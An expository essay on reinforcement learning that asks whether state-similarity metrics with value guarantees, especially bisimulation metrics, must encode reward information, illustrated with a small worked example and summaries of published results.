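# Whether a state similarity that preserves value must already encode the values

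## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards. In that field, a state similarity measures how alike two of the agent's possible situations are. Researchers want such measures because an agent that knows how good one situation is can reuse that estimate for similar situations, and so has less to learn. The reuse is sound only if similar situations are about equally good, and researchers have proved this for several similarities. But according to one argument, any similarity with such a proof must already contain the facts about what is good, so a similarity built without those facts could not supply them. If this is right, it limits what an agent can carry over when it takes on a new task or replaces its whole model of the world.

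### States, rewards and values

The usual model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) defines a finite MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from any state to any other under each action, and a reward, which is a number for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model also includes a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

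Reward is what a state yields immediately. Value is the expected sum of rewards from that state on, with the next reward multiplied by γ, the one after by γ², and so on. A state with no reward can still have a high value if it leads to rewards later. Value depends on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and most results concern the optimal value, which the best policy achieves.

A world of five states, small enough to check by hand, can show all this. Two roads, E and W, each lead home (H) in one step. A cliff road, C, leads in one step to being lost (L). Home and lost are permanent. There are no choices to make, so there is only one policy, and its value is the optimal value. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

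Under reward 1, the agent gets 1 for every step it spends at home and 0 everywhere else. The value of home is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Each of the two good roads gives no reward and leads in one step to a state with value 10, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The cliff road and being lost have value 0. Reward 2 is the same, except that road E also gives 1, which raises its value to 1 + 9 = 10 and leaves the other values unchanged.

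| State | Next state | Reward 1 | Value under reward 1 | Reward 2 | Value under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| E | H | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| W | H | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C | L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transitions are the same under both rewards, so someone who knew only which state follows which could not tell E from W except by name.

### Distances with a guarantee

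The similarities at issue are distances between states. No distance is negative, a state is at distance zero from itself, the distance from s to t equals the distance from t to s, and a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct way (the triangle inequality). Unlike in ordinary geometry, two different states may be at distance zero, which amounts to merging them. Such a distance is called a pseudometric, though Ferns and colleagues write "semimetric".

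A distance d comes with a value-continuity guarantee if there is a constant K such that, for every two states s and t,

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ K · d(s, t),

where V is the value. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, treat this as one of several grades of continuity and call it by its mathematical name, uniform Lipschitz continuity. What it buys is easy to see on the roads. If K is 2, the distance between E and W is 0.5, and the agent has learned that E is worth 9, then W must be worth something between 8 and 10, and the agent knows this without ever having taken W. Le Lan and colleagues ran the same inference in bulk on 100 randomly generated MDPs of 200 states each. They took the values of a sample of states as known and gave every other state the value of its nearest neighbour in the sample.

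The guarantee is only that close states have similar values, so states with similar values can be any distance apart. For example, H and E are both worth 10 under reward 2, but a distance that puts them far apart still satisfies the guarantee.

Le Lan and colleagues construct a five-state world to illustrate the range of possible distances. One distance isolates every state, one lumps all five together, and one falls in between, grouping states by their long-run behaviour. The optimal value is continuous under the isolating and behavioural distances, but not under the one that lumps all the states together. Under the isolating distance, however, nothing learned about one state helps with another. A useful similarity therefore has to merge the right states, or at least bring them close.

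### Why a distance without rewards would be worth having

A similarity is reward-free if it is built from states, actions and transitions alone, before anyone specifies a reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) uses "reward-free" in this way, for an MDP that the agent studies before the reward is specified. A reward-free similarity is appealing for an agent that will face many tasks in one world, since the agent could do the most demanding part of the work once.

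There is a stranger case, in which the agent's world stays as it was and its description of the world changes. An ontology is the set of states or variables in which a model describes the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goals refer to the states of one ontology and which then adopts a better one, where those goals may have no definite meaning; this is an ontological crisis. His example is an agent schooled in classical physics, with the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms, and its new quantum model may contain no atoms at all. LessWrong, a discussion site with much writing on AI, gives a human case, the believer who loses faith in God and with it the point of many of their aims. In MDP terms, the agent has rewards and values for its old states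 and none for its new ones. A distance between old states and new states, computed from how the two models behave and backed by a guarantee, would help a great deal: for each new state the agent could look up the nearest old one and borrow its value, with a known margin of error. The distance would have to do without rewards for the new states, because those are exactly what the agent lacks. (de Blanc himself looked for a map between the models that their structure alone determines.)

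*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines a distance between states in two different MDPs. It proves that the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them, which is the guarantee above with K equal to 1. It also bounds the loss when an agent takes a policy from one MDP and follows it in the other. The distance extends the bisimulation metric, which adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between next-state distributions. Computing it therefore requires a reward in both models, and an agent in a crisis does not yet have one for its new model.

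### The argument, step by step

The argument is meant to show that any formula for a state similarity that preserves value needs the rewards, not just a particular formula. It has four steps.

1. A distance with a value-continuity guarantee must keep apart any two states whose values differ.
2. Which states differ in value depends on the reward.
3. So a distance with the guarantee must contain information about the values.
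4. So a reward-free distance cannot carry values in general, whether to a new task or to a new model of the world.

Step 1 follows directly from the inequality. If d(s, t) is zero, then K times d(s, t) is zero for any K, so the two values must be equal. States with different values must therefore be a positive distance apart.

The two rewards on the roads illustrate step 2. A distance may merge E with W under reward 1, where both are worth 9, but not under reward 2. Ferns and colleagues give an example that shows the same thing for a strict notion of equivalence, on which two states are equivalent only if they have the same immediate reward and the same chances of moving into each class of equivalent states. Their MDP has four states, s, t, u and v, and only v can have a nonzero reward. If v's reward is zero, all four states are equivalent. If it is positive, however small, v is equivalent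 to no other state, and s and t remain equivalent only if they have the same chance of moving to v.

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show why this matters for transfer between tasks. They describe a grid of nine cells in which the agent gets a reward for entering the right-hand column. For an agent that moves at random, cells in the same column have the same value, so three merged states can replace the nine. If the reward moved to the top row, cells in the same column would no longer have the same value, and merging them would be misleading. More generally, Lehnert and Littman say that merged states are fit for use in another task only if the equivalences behind the merger still hold there.

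LessWrong's *ontology identification* makes a related, informal argument about a hypothetical machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, in a model where atoms are basic. When the machine discovers nuclei, it has to determine whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Every physical fact about the isotope may still leave this undecided. The article concludes that "rebinding the terms of a utility function decides a value-laden question". In terms of similarity, carbon-14 is close to ordinary carbon for someone who cares about bonds and less close for someone who cares about weight.

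### Three things "contain the values" could mean

Most of the weight rests on step 3, and the phrase "contain information about the values" has at least three readings.

The weakest guarantee is separation, which means that the distance keeps apart all states whose values differ. It doesn't specify how far apart they are or which has the higher value. Separation is always relative to a reward, or to a reward family, meaning the set of reward functions for which the guarantee should hold. Merging E and W is harmless if the family contains only reward 1, but violates separation if reward 2 is added. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) formalize the idea for worlds with choices. They call a representation of states "Q*-sufficient" with respect to a set of reward functions if it merges two states only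 when every action has the same optimal value in both, for each reward in the set. Reward-free methods can fail this test. One method they study retains the information that the present state carries about later states but ignores actions. In a world of four states, it can merge two in which the agent must act differently to reach the reward, and planning with the merged states earned half the optimal return. They prove that another method, which retains the information that state and action together carry about the next state, passes for all reward functions under ideal conditions, including data from every state.

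Recoverability is the stronger condition that someone who has only the table of distances can compute the values from it. The clearest candidate is a distance equal to the difference in value, a type that Le Lan and colleagues study. Under reward 1, this distance puts H at 1 from E and W and at 10 from C and L. Even this table doesn't quite determine the values, because it would be the same if being lost were worth 10, home 0 and the good roads 1. A reader who also knows what H and L are worth can compute the rest.

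On the third reading, dependence on reward, the distance cannot be constructed without consulting the reward. This is a property of the method of construction, and it may not be apparent from the finished table. Suppose someone who has never heard of reward 1 scores each state by how soon it leads to H, giving 10 to H itself, 9 to a state one step away and 0 to a state that never reaches H, and then takes the differences between scores. The result is exactly the value-difference table for reward 1. The builder used no reward function but did choose H, and it would be odd to call that choice neutral about what is good.

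A distance can satisfy either of these readings without satisfying the other. For example, a distance that is 1 between any two different states separates them all. For every reward function between 0 and 1 on the five road states, all values lie between 0 and 10, so the guarantee holds with K equal to 10. Le Lan and colleagues prove the general version, that every bounded function is continuous in this sense for this distance. But swapping the names of H and L leaves the table of distances unchanged, so no calculation from the table could show which of them is worth having, and the table can be written down without knowing the reward. The difference in immediate reward, used as a distance, is an example of the opposite case. It depends directly on the reward, but under reward 1 it puts E and C at distance zero although one is worth 9 and the other nothing. Rakelly and colleagues found a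 similar failure in a method that retains what is needed to infer the agent's actions, where adding a term for the immediate reward did not make the method sufficient.

Step 1 shows only that the distance separates states of different value. With finitely many states, this separation is equivalent to the guarantee if K can be arbitrarily large, because the guarantee holds when K is the largest ratio of difference in value to distance among pairs of states with different values. Fixing K in advance adds a minimum distance for each pair (with K equal to 1, E and C must be at least 9 apart under reward 1), but a minimum distance still does not reveal a value. The argument needs a further premise to get from "the distance keeps E and C apart" to "the values of E and C can be read off the distance", and another to conclude that nobody could have built the distance without the reward.

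A defender of the argument could appeal to generalization. A distance of 1 between every two different states satisfies the guarantee, but it doesn't help an agent learn about W from E because it makes no two states close. Le Lan and colleagues hold that any metric that allows generalization must in some sense reflect how the agent and its environment interact. If a similarity must also place some different states close together to be useful, its designer has to decide which differences to ignore. In the roads example, the same decision about E and W is right for one reward and wrong for the other.

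## The bisimulation metric, which is built from reward

The bisimulation metric is the distance with a value-continuity guarantee that best fits the argument. It is defined using reward, so that two states are far apart only if they yield different rewards, now or later. The short proof of the guarantee shows where information about value enters.

### The definition

Ferns and colleagues began with the strict equivalence of states described above, which demands exactly equal probabilities. An agent usually estimates probabilities from experience, and the slightest error can then split two states that it should treat alike. Ferns and colleagues wanted a distance that would vary smoothly with the rewards and probabilities. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, write it in its simplest form, as the function d that satisfies, for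 every two states s and t,

d(s, t) = max over actions a of ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ).

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the list of probabilities for the next state. The metric takes the maximum over actions, so two states are close only if every action has similar results in both.

W_d is the Wasserstein distance, which turns a distance between states into a distance between lists of probabilities. The probabilities for the state after s can be pictured as heaps of sand, and those for the state after t as holes that the same sand has to fill. Each move of sand from one state to another adds the amount moved times the distance d between the two states, and W_d is the smallest total for any plan that fills every hole. If s and t each have only one possible next state, there is one heap and one hole, so W_d is the distance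 between the two next states.

Another road, the muddy road M, leads home (H) with probability 0.8 and to being lost (L) with probability 0.2. E always leads to H, so matching M's outcomes means moving 0.2 of the probability from H to L. H and L are 10 apart under reward 1, as computed below, so the distance between the two outcome distributions is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9 gives a distance of 1.8 between E and M, which equals the difference between their values, 9 and 7.2.

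The definition is circular, since d appears on both sides. A function that satisfies such an equation is a fixed point: putting it into the right-hand side gives the same function back. Ferns and colleagues find it by starting with a distance of zero between all states, putting that into the right-hand side to get a new distance, and repeating. Each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of at least γ. For reward 1 on the roads, the rounds look like this:

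| Round | H–L | E–C | E–H | E–W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Round 1 counts only differences in immediate reward. Roads E and C both give zero reward, so the distance between them stays at zero until round 2, when it becomes the discounted distance between H and L, where the roads lead. In the limit, the distance between H and L equals 1 plus 0.9 times itself, so it is 10. E and W give the same reward and lead to the same place, so the distance between them stays at zero.

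(Ferns and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and put weights on the two terms, with 1 − γ and γ as the natural choice. On the roads, this divides every distance by 10 and changes nothing else.)

### Why close states have close values

An agent can compute values in rounds too. Let V₀ be zero everywhere, and let Vₙ₊₁(s) be the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward from s plus γ times the average of Vₙ over the next states. These numbers converge to the optimal values. Ferns and colleagues prove by induction that after every round n, the values of two states differ by at most the distance between them, so |Vₙ(s) − Vₙ(t)| ≤ dₙ(s, t).

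In round 0 both sides are zero. Suppose the inequality holds after round n.

1. For each action, compare what it earns from s with what it earns from t. The best totals over all actions cannot differ by more than the largest of these gaps. Each gap is at most the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference between the two averages of Vₙ.
2. Take any plan for moving the sand. A unit that moves from state x to state y changes the average of Vₙ by Vₙ(y) − Vₙ(x). By assumption this is at most dₙ(x, y) in size, which is what moving the unit costs. So the averages differ by no more than the total cost of the plan, and the cheapest plan costs W, computed with dₙ.
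3. The gap for each action is therefore at most |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| plus γ times W. The largest of these bounds is dₙ₊₁(s, t), by the definition of the next round.

In the limit, the optimal values of s and t differ by at most d(s, t), which is the guarantee with K = 1.

Under reward 1 the bound is exact for every pair of the original five states, but it can be loose for other states. Suppose we add a road B that gives a reward of 9 once and then leads to L. B has value 9, the same as E, but its distance from E is 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, because the metric adds up absolute differences, so a gain now cannot offset a loss later. B and E are then the two states farthest apart in the enlarged world, even though they are equally good. The metric separates states of different value and depends on the reward, but the size of a distance does not determine the difference in value.

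Computing the metric also takes far more work than computing the values. Every round requires solving a transport problem for each action and each pair of states, while an agent with the same rewards and probabilities could run the rounds for V with much less computation. Ferns and colleagues computed all the distances on a grid of 25 cells only to study the metric, and they note that doing so is not practical. They intend the metric to be used for merging states with a known bound on the error. If every state in a cluster lies within ε of the cluster's central state, then with their weights the value of the merged state is off by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 this is 200ε, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of 2 on values that run from 0 to 10.

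If the agent keeps the distances it computed for reward 1 when the task changes to reward 2, E and W are still at distance zero even though their values are 10 and 9, and no choice of K fixes this. Recomputing the metric with reward 2 correctly puts them 1 apart. The proof only requires the metric's first term to be at least as large as the difference in reward, so the guarantee for the old distances also covers any reward that differs between states by no more than reward 1 does, such as half of reward 1 or reward 1 plus a constant. Reward 2 isn't covered because it differs between two states where reward 1 is the same.

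### Without the reward term

Removing the reward difference from the definition leaves d(s, t) = max over a of γ · W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)). Setting every distance to zero solves this equation, because W_d is an average of distances between states and is then zero too. For γ below 1, this is the only solution. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. W_d can't exceed D, so every distance is at most γD. That includes D itself, and D ≤ γD only if D is zero. Without reward, the metric therefore can't distinguish any two states, including home and being lost.

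With the reward term restored, the same reasoning gives D ≤ G + γD, where G is the largest difference in reward, so D ≤ G/(1 − γ). Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) prove a bound of this kind in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*. In the roads example, G is 1 and the bound is 10, which is the distance between H and L.

The transitions thus only pass on differences that something else has introduced. Zurek and colleagues describe a game that shows this. Starting from a pair of states, a challenger picks an action in one of them, trying to expose a difference. A matcher then picks an action in the other state (for the original metric, it has to be the same action) and chooses how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger collects the absolute difference between the two rewards, and play moves on to the next pair of states. The distance between two states is what the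 challenger can win by starting there. If every state gives the same reward, the challenger wins nothing, however much the futures of the two states diverge.

When γ = 1, however, later rewards count in full, and the equation without rewards has many solutions on the roads. In these solutions, H, E and W are at distance zero from one another, as are C and L, but the distance between the two groups can be any number. The transitions therefore distinguish the roads that lead home from the one that doesn't, but they don't determine how much the difference matters. Zurek and colleagues point out that fixed points need not be unique without discounting, and they define the metric as the value of the game instead. With no rewards, that value is again zero.

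Deleting the reward term is equivalent to setting every reward to zero, which makes all states equally good. Merging them is then correct, but it does not help an agent that expects a reward later. The calculation supports step 4 of the argument only for this formula. It shows that the first term must contain some difference between states, but this does not have to be a difference in reward. Another distance in its place would spread through the transitions in the same way.

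### Collapse in learned representations

A milder version of this happens in practice, when rewards exist but the agent has rarely received them. An agent that sees through a camera usually has an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers. Researchers train encoders so that the distances between these lists match bisimulation distances, which should remove irrelevant detail. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the example of a robot pouring coffee, where the colour of the walls has little effect on the correct action. They studied Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains the encoder and the policy together. Taking a maximum over all actions is impractical when actions vary continuously, so DBC uses an on-policy metric, which compares the average reward and the next states under the agent's current policy.

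This change makes collapse more likely. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no on-policy distance can exceed a fixed multiple of the largest difference in the rewards that the current policy obtains. If the policy has not yet found the reward, it obtains the same reward in every state, so all distances are zero. The original metric avoids this because its maximum includes the action that would have earned the reward. The collapse can then sustain itself, since the policy chooses actions from the encoder's output, which carries no information about the state if every image maps to the same list. An earlier proof that DBC converges had assumed a policy that improves continuously. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also derive that, in worlds without chance, the average distance between states is a fixed multiple of the average difference in reward. In a pole-balancing task, the measured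 ratio settled at the predicted value.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to the on-policy metric on other grounds. In their example, a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal chance in each of two states, but the action that earns the 1 differs between them. The average rewards are equal, so the metric merges the two states. The policy's value is the same in both, so the guarantee still holds, but the agent loses the information about which action earns the 1. Zhang and colleagues instead average the absolute differences between the rewards of individual actions, and they prove a value bound for the new distance. This distance still depends on reward as much as the old one did, since it is zero everywhere if all rewards are equal.

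Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tried three remedies, which bring in quite different information.

The norm constraint caps the size of the encoder's output. It is meant to prevent the opposite failure, explosion, in which a learned transition model keeps predicting points farther out than any real state and the distances grow without bound. The cap depends on the range of possible rewards, but because it is only an upper limit, a fully collapsed encoder still satisfies it.

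Another remedy gives the agent an intrinsic reward wherever its model predicts the next state badly. Since the metric uses the sum of the intrinsic and real rewards, this creates distances between states before the agent finds any real reward. These distances measure novelty. If the agent has taken road E often and road W never, the intrinsic reward separates them although both are worth 9. If all five states are equally familiar, it separates none of them. The guarantee now holds for values under the combined reward, which changes as the agent learns. The hope is that novelty leads the agent to the real reward and then fades.

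The remaining remedy requires that a second network can infer the agent's action from the encoder's outputs before and after the action. This preserves the information the agent needs to see the effects of its own actions, without using reward. In the roads example, the agent has no choice of action, so this requirement would not separate any states. Rakelly and colleagues' result above also shows that an encoder can meet such a requirement and still merge states of different value.

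In the pole-balancing experiment, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong shrank the range of angles that earned a reward to 1 percent of the usual 12 degrees, and in some runs added random noise to the agent's observations. DBC failed even without noise, but the failure they observed there was explosion, and capping the encoder's output was enough to fix it. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that uses no bisimulation metric, solved the task without noise and failed at a high noise level. The cap together with intrinsic reward succeeded in both conditions. In a second task, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill and gets a large reward only at the top. Every method without intrinsic reward stayed near zero, and DBC with intrinsic reward but without the cap was unstable and failed to solve the task. This is the best evidence that a missing reward does harm, but intrinsic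 reward also makes the agent explore, so the success doesn't show that the problem was in the distances. In a third task, a pendulum with sparse rewards, the changes did not improve on DBC.

DBC weights the reward term by 1 and the transition term by γ. Giving both terms a weight of 0.5 made DBC much more robust on the pole task, even though the general bound that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove then no longer rules out any difference in value. These experiments used γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no two values can differ by more than 100. With the new weights, the bound allows two states at distance zero to differ in value by 196.

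### Predicted rewards

A remedy from 2026 changes the reward term itself. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, train a network to predict, for each state and action, a normal distribution over rewards, with a mean and a variance. Their metric then compares random draws from these predictions where the old one compared actual rewards. They prove that among states whose true reward is zero, the expected distance is above zero, and at most

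c_R/(1 − c_T) · (2/√π) · √Σ,

where c_R and c_T are the weights on the reward and transition terms and Σ is the variance of the prediction error.

The proof shows that the separation comes from error in the predicted rewards. If the true reward is zero, a draw from the prediction is entirely error. Two independent errors with variance Σ differ on average by (2/√π)√Σ, or about 1.13 standard deviations, and the transitions multiply this by up to 1/(1 − c_T). The designers also set a minimum for the predicted variance, so the difference cannot vanish as the network learns. This noise prevents the encoder from collapsing, but it provides no information about which states are good or how to arrange them. If the variance is the same in all states, the noise adds as much to the distance between E and W, which have the same value under reward 1, as to the distance between E and C, whose values differ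 by 9.

Once the agent has met some rewards, the predictor does contribute information about value, and more than the immediate reward would. Liang and colleagues train it on the discounted sum of the rewards over several steps, which is a short-range estimate of value. A two-step version on the roads would predict 0.9 for E and 0 for C, although both pay nothing at once. All of this comes from rewards that the agent has received. It also takes the method outside its own value bound, whose proof assumes that the predictions are right on average about the immediate reward. (The last step of that proof further needs weights of at least 1 on the reward term and γ on the transition term, which the theorem doesn't require.)

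The full method adds an exploration bonus, computed from how the agent's distance to an average state changes with each step. Liang and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks with camera input and rewards mostly for success, with three runs per task. It had the highest success rate on five of them. On pushing an object back to a target, it reached 98.4 percent, against 65.0 percent for the next best method, an earlier one that also uses a bisimulation-type metric. On the sixth task, closing a box, it came slightly behind a curiosity-based method, 96.8 percent to 97.3. They also compared the metric using predicted rewards with the metric using actual rewards, both without the bonus, and predicted rewards did clearly better on most of the three tasks tested. That comparison does not separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the multi-step target.

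They also tested the bonus in mazes with no reward, measuring how much of the maze the agent visited in 100,000 steps. In one square maze, the agent with the bonus covered 87 percent, compared with 71 percent for the best competing method. In a maze with a bottleneck, it covered 47 percent, compared with 46. Because these mazes had no reward, the distances used to compute the bonus could reflect only the predictor's output and the agent's movements, but they still helped the agent find new places.

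## Separating every state, or measuring value itself

The bisimulation metric depends on reward, but many other distances also meet the guarantee. The discrete metric is a simple one at one extreme. It puts every two different states at distance 1, so building it takes no knowledge of value. The difference in value itself is equally simple and is at the other extreme. It is the smallest distance that meets the guarantee with K equal to 1, and building it takes complete knowledge of value. Even so, a full table of these differences does not show which states are good.

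### The discrete metric

The discrete metric meets the guarantee for every bounded value function. Le Lan and colleagues, who call it the identity metric, give a short proof. Any two different states are at distance 1, and their values differ by at most the gap between the highest and lowest values, so K can be that gap.

Uniform continuity, a weaker property, doesn't need the bound. It requires that for any tolerance, there is a distance within which no two states differ in value by more than that tolerance. Under the discrete metric, a distance of one half works for every tolerance, because no two different states are that close.

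The discrete metric thus refutes step 3 of the argument if the step is read as a claim about dependence on reward or about recoverability. It does not refute the third reading, separation, because it separates every pair of distinct states.

Some of the information about value has moved into K, as a defender of the argument might point out, since an agent has to know how far apart values can be to use the guarantee. But K is a single number for the whole world, so it does not distinguish one state from another.

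The guarantee is also useless here. Suppose the agent has learned that road E has a value of 9. With K equal to 10, the guarantee only places W's value between −1 and 19, and the agent already knew that every value lies between 0 and 10.

### The difference in value

The distance |V(s) − V(t)| is at the other extreme. It obeys the triangle inequality because absolute differences between numbers do. Among distances that meet the guarantee with K = 1, it is the smallest for every pair of states.

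Le Lan and colleagues study a slightly larger version based on action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Their distance is the largest difference between Q(s, a) and Q(t, a) over all actions a, so two states are close only if each action has about the same value in both. This lets an agent reuse both its choice of action and its value estimate in a nearby state. They define the distance for the optimal policy, for a given policy, and for all policies at once. The last of these takes the largest difference that any policy produces. In the roads example, where the agent has no choice of action, all three equal the difference in state value.

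This similarity is the strongest candidate for containing the values, but its table for reward 1 also fits a world where being lost is worth 10, home 0 and the good roads 1. Those are the values for an agent that gets 1 for every step it spends anywhere except at home. So the table of similarities is the same whether the agent's goal is to get home or to avoid it.

A table of value differences determines the value function up to an added constant and a change of sign. In this table, H and L are the two states farthest apart, at distance 10. Wherever H lies on the number line, L must lie 10 above or 10 below it. E is 1 from H and 9 from L, so it must lie between them. The same reasoning fixes every other state, so only the value of H and the direction in which L lies are left undetermined.

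Knowing one state's value isn't enough to determine the others. If the agent learns that L is worth 0, H could still be worth 10 or −10. Knowing two values isn't enough either if they are equal. If E and W are both worth 9, then either H is worth 10 and L is worth 0, or H is worth 8 and L is worth 18. But once the agent knows two different values, it can work out all the rest.

The sign is uncertain because the distance from s to t must equal the distance from t to s. If we instead define the distance from s to t as V(s) − V(t) when that is positive and 0 otherwise, home is at distance 10 from being lost, and being lost is at distance 0 from home. The table then shows which state is better, and one known value is enough to recover the others. Zurek and colleagues define directed versions of the bisimulation metric for a different reason. With suitable choices, these stay finite in some undiscounted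 worlds where the symmetric versions can be infinite.

### A similarity excludes value functions

A distance with the guarantee limits what the values can be without specifying them. If two states are at distance ε, the guarantee rules out every value function on which they differ by more than Kε. Each pair of states gives one such constraint.

The list contains everything that the guarantee implies, and the distance can be rebuilt from it. To see why, pick a state t and give every state x the value K · d(x, t). By the triangle inequality, any two of these values differ by at most K times the distance between their states, so the guarantee allows this function. On it, s and t differ by exactly K · d(s, t). The largest difference that any allowed function shows between two states is therefore K times their distance. (Only this product matters. Halving all the distances and doubling K changes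 nothing.)

The table below applies this to the roads.

| Distance | K | Value functions it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All states at 0 | any | only those with the same value everywhere |
| All different states at 1 | 1 | those with highest and lowest values at most 1 apart |
| All different states at 1 | 10 | those with highest and lowest values at most 10 apart, including the ones for rewards 1 and 2 |
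| E and W at 0, other pairs at 1 | 10 | as in the row above, but only if E and W are equally good, which excludes reward 2 |
| Value difference for reward 1 | 1 | those with E equal to W, C equal to L, H within 1 of E, and E within 9 of L |

The trivial metric, in the top row, excludes the most functions. Le Lan and colleagues prove that only constant functions are continuous under it, in any of their senses of continuity. The discrete metric allows every bounded function, provided K can be large enough.

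If the guarantee allows some value function, it also allows that function with its sign flipped or a constant added, because neither change affects the size of any difference. It also allows flatter versions, including a constant function. This is true of every distance, however much its builder knew about the reward, so the guarantee alone can never show that one state is better than another. The table of value differences came close to showing it only because its reader knew that the distances were exact differences. If that reader learns that H is worth 10 and E is worth 9, L must be worth 0, whereas if the distances were known only to be upper bounds, L could be worth anything from 0 to 18.

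Excluding a value function amounts to excluding a reward, because any function V on the states is the value function of some reward. That reward equals, in each state s, V(s) minus γ times the average of V over the next states. If rewards can be any numbers, the transitions alone therefore rule out no value function, and every exclusion is an assumption about which rewards the agent will meet. Part of the original argument still holds. A distance does not have to contain the values, but if it helps an agent to generalize, it has to exclude some value functions, and its builder needs some reason to think that the true one is not among them. The builder of the value difference has that reason because they have already computed the true value function, but a reward-free distance needs a different justification.

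However, the inequality is stricter than practice requires. Under reward 2, a distance that merges E and W fails the guarantee for every K, but an agent that gives both roads the same estimate will be off by at most 1. Le Lan and colleagues show that this happens generally when a designer groups states whose values differ by up to some tolerance. The value function may not be continuous under such a grouping, but the error within a group never exceeds the tolerance.

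### Six distances on random worlds

In 2021, Le Lan and colleagues compared six distances in nearest-neighbour experiments on random worlds. For each state and each of the 5 actions, a program randomly picked the number of possible next states, from 1 to 200, then the states themselves and their probabilities, and then a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers varied the fraction of states whose optimal values they revealed, and repeated the test 50 times for each world. They then did the same for action values.

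All six distances use the complete model, including its rewards. Two are binary versions of the bisimulation metric and its "lax" variant, equal to 0 for exactly equivalent states and 1 for all others. The lax variant may match an action in one state with a different action in the other.

| Distance | Carrying over optimal values | Carrying over action values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence, 0 or 1 | poor | poor |
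| Exact lax equivalence, 0 or 1 | poor | poor |
| Bisimulation metric | worse than its lax variant | generalizes, but worse than the two action-value distances |
| Lax bisimulation metric | best | poor |
| Difference in optimal action values | clearly behind the lax metric | very good |
| Largest difference in action values over 50 policies | worse than the difference in optimal action values | better than the bisimulation metric |

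The two distances based on exact equivalence did badly because they had nearly become the discrete metric. Rewards in these worlds are random decimals, so two states practically never have exactly the same ones, and almost every state is equivalent only to itself. Every revealed state is then equally near to an unrevealed one, and the choice of "nearest" neighbour is arbitrary. In the test on action values, the average error of the poor performers fell linearly as more states were revealed, as one would expect if each newly revealed state corrected only its own error.

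The lax metric could do best on optimal values because the test left out the plain difference in value, which is the smallest distance with the guarantee. The test used the action-value version, which is stricter. For example, two states might have the same prospects, except that going left earns a reward of 1 in one of them and going right earns it in the other. They are equally good, and the lax metric puts them at distance 0, while the action-value distance puts them 1 apart. The lax metric failed at carrying over action values because that task needs the stricter distance: an agent that treated the two states alike would go the wrong way in one of them.

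In another experiment, Le Lan and colleagues grouped the states into 1 to 200 clusters and computed action values for the clusters. Clustering by the difference in optimal action values again worked well, and it also beat the distance based on 50 policies. This surprised them because the calculation passes through many intermediate policies, so one might expect a distance that covers all policies to help.

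Their explanation for the whole pattern is that a distance has to keep the function the agent wants to carry over continuous, and that among the distances that do, the coarser ones generalize better. They count one distance as at least as coarse as another if it is never more than a fixed multiple of the other. Continuity under a coarser distance rules out more possible functions, so knowing one state's value narrows the possible values of nearby states further. The bisimulation metric did worse because it separates states whenever some sequence of actions could distinguish them, even if no sensible agent would take those actions.

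The results rank distances by how informative they are once computed, not by how useful they are to an agent that is still learning. Computing the difference in optimal action values requires knowing those values for all 200 states, including the values that the test treats as unknown. The bisimulation metric avoids this circularity but takes far more computation. Le Lan and colleagues estimate that the computation grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, compared with the square for the action-value difference. Every distance in the comparison depends on reward, so the experiments do not show how a reward-free distance would have performed.

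### The price of isolating states

*On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) quantifies the failure of isolating every state. It considers an agent that describes each state by a list of features and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of those features. The agent learns the weights from a sample of states, having seen one noisy total of discounted rewards for each.

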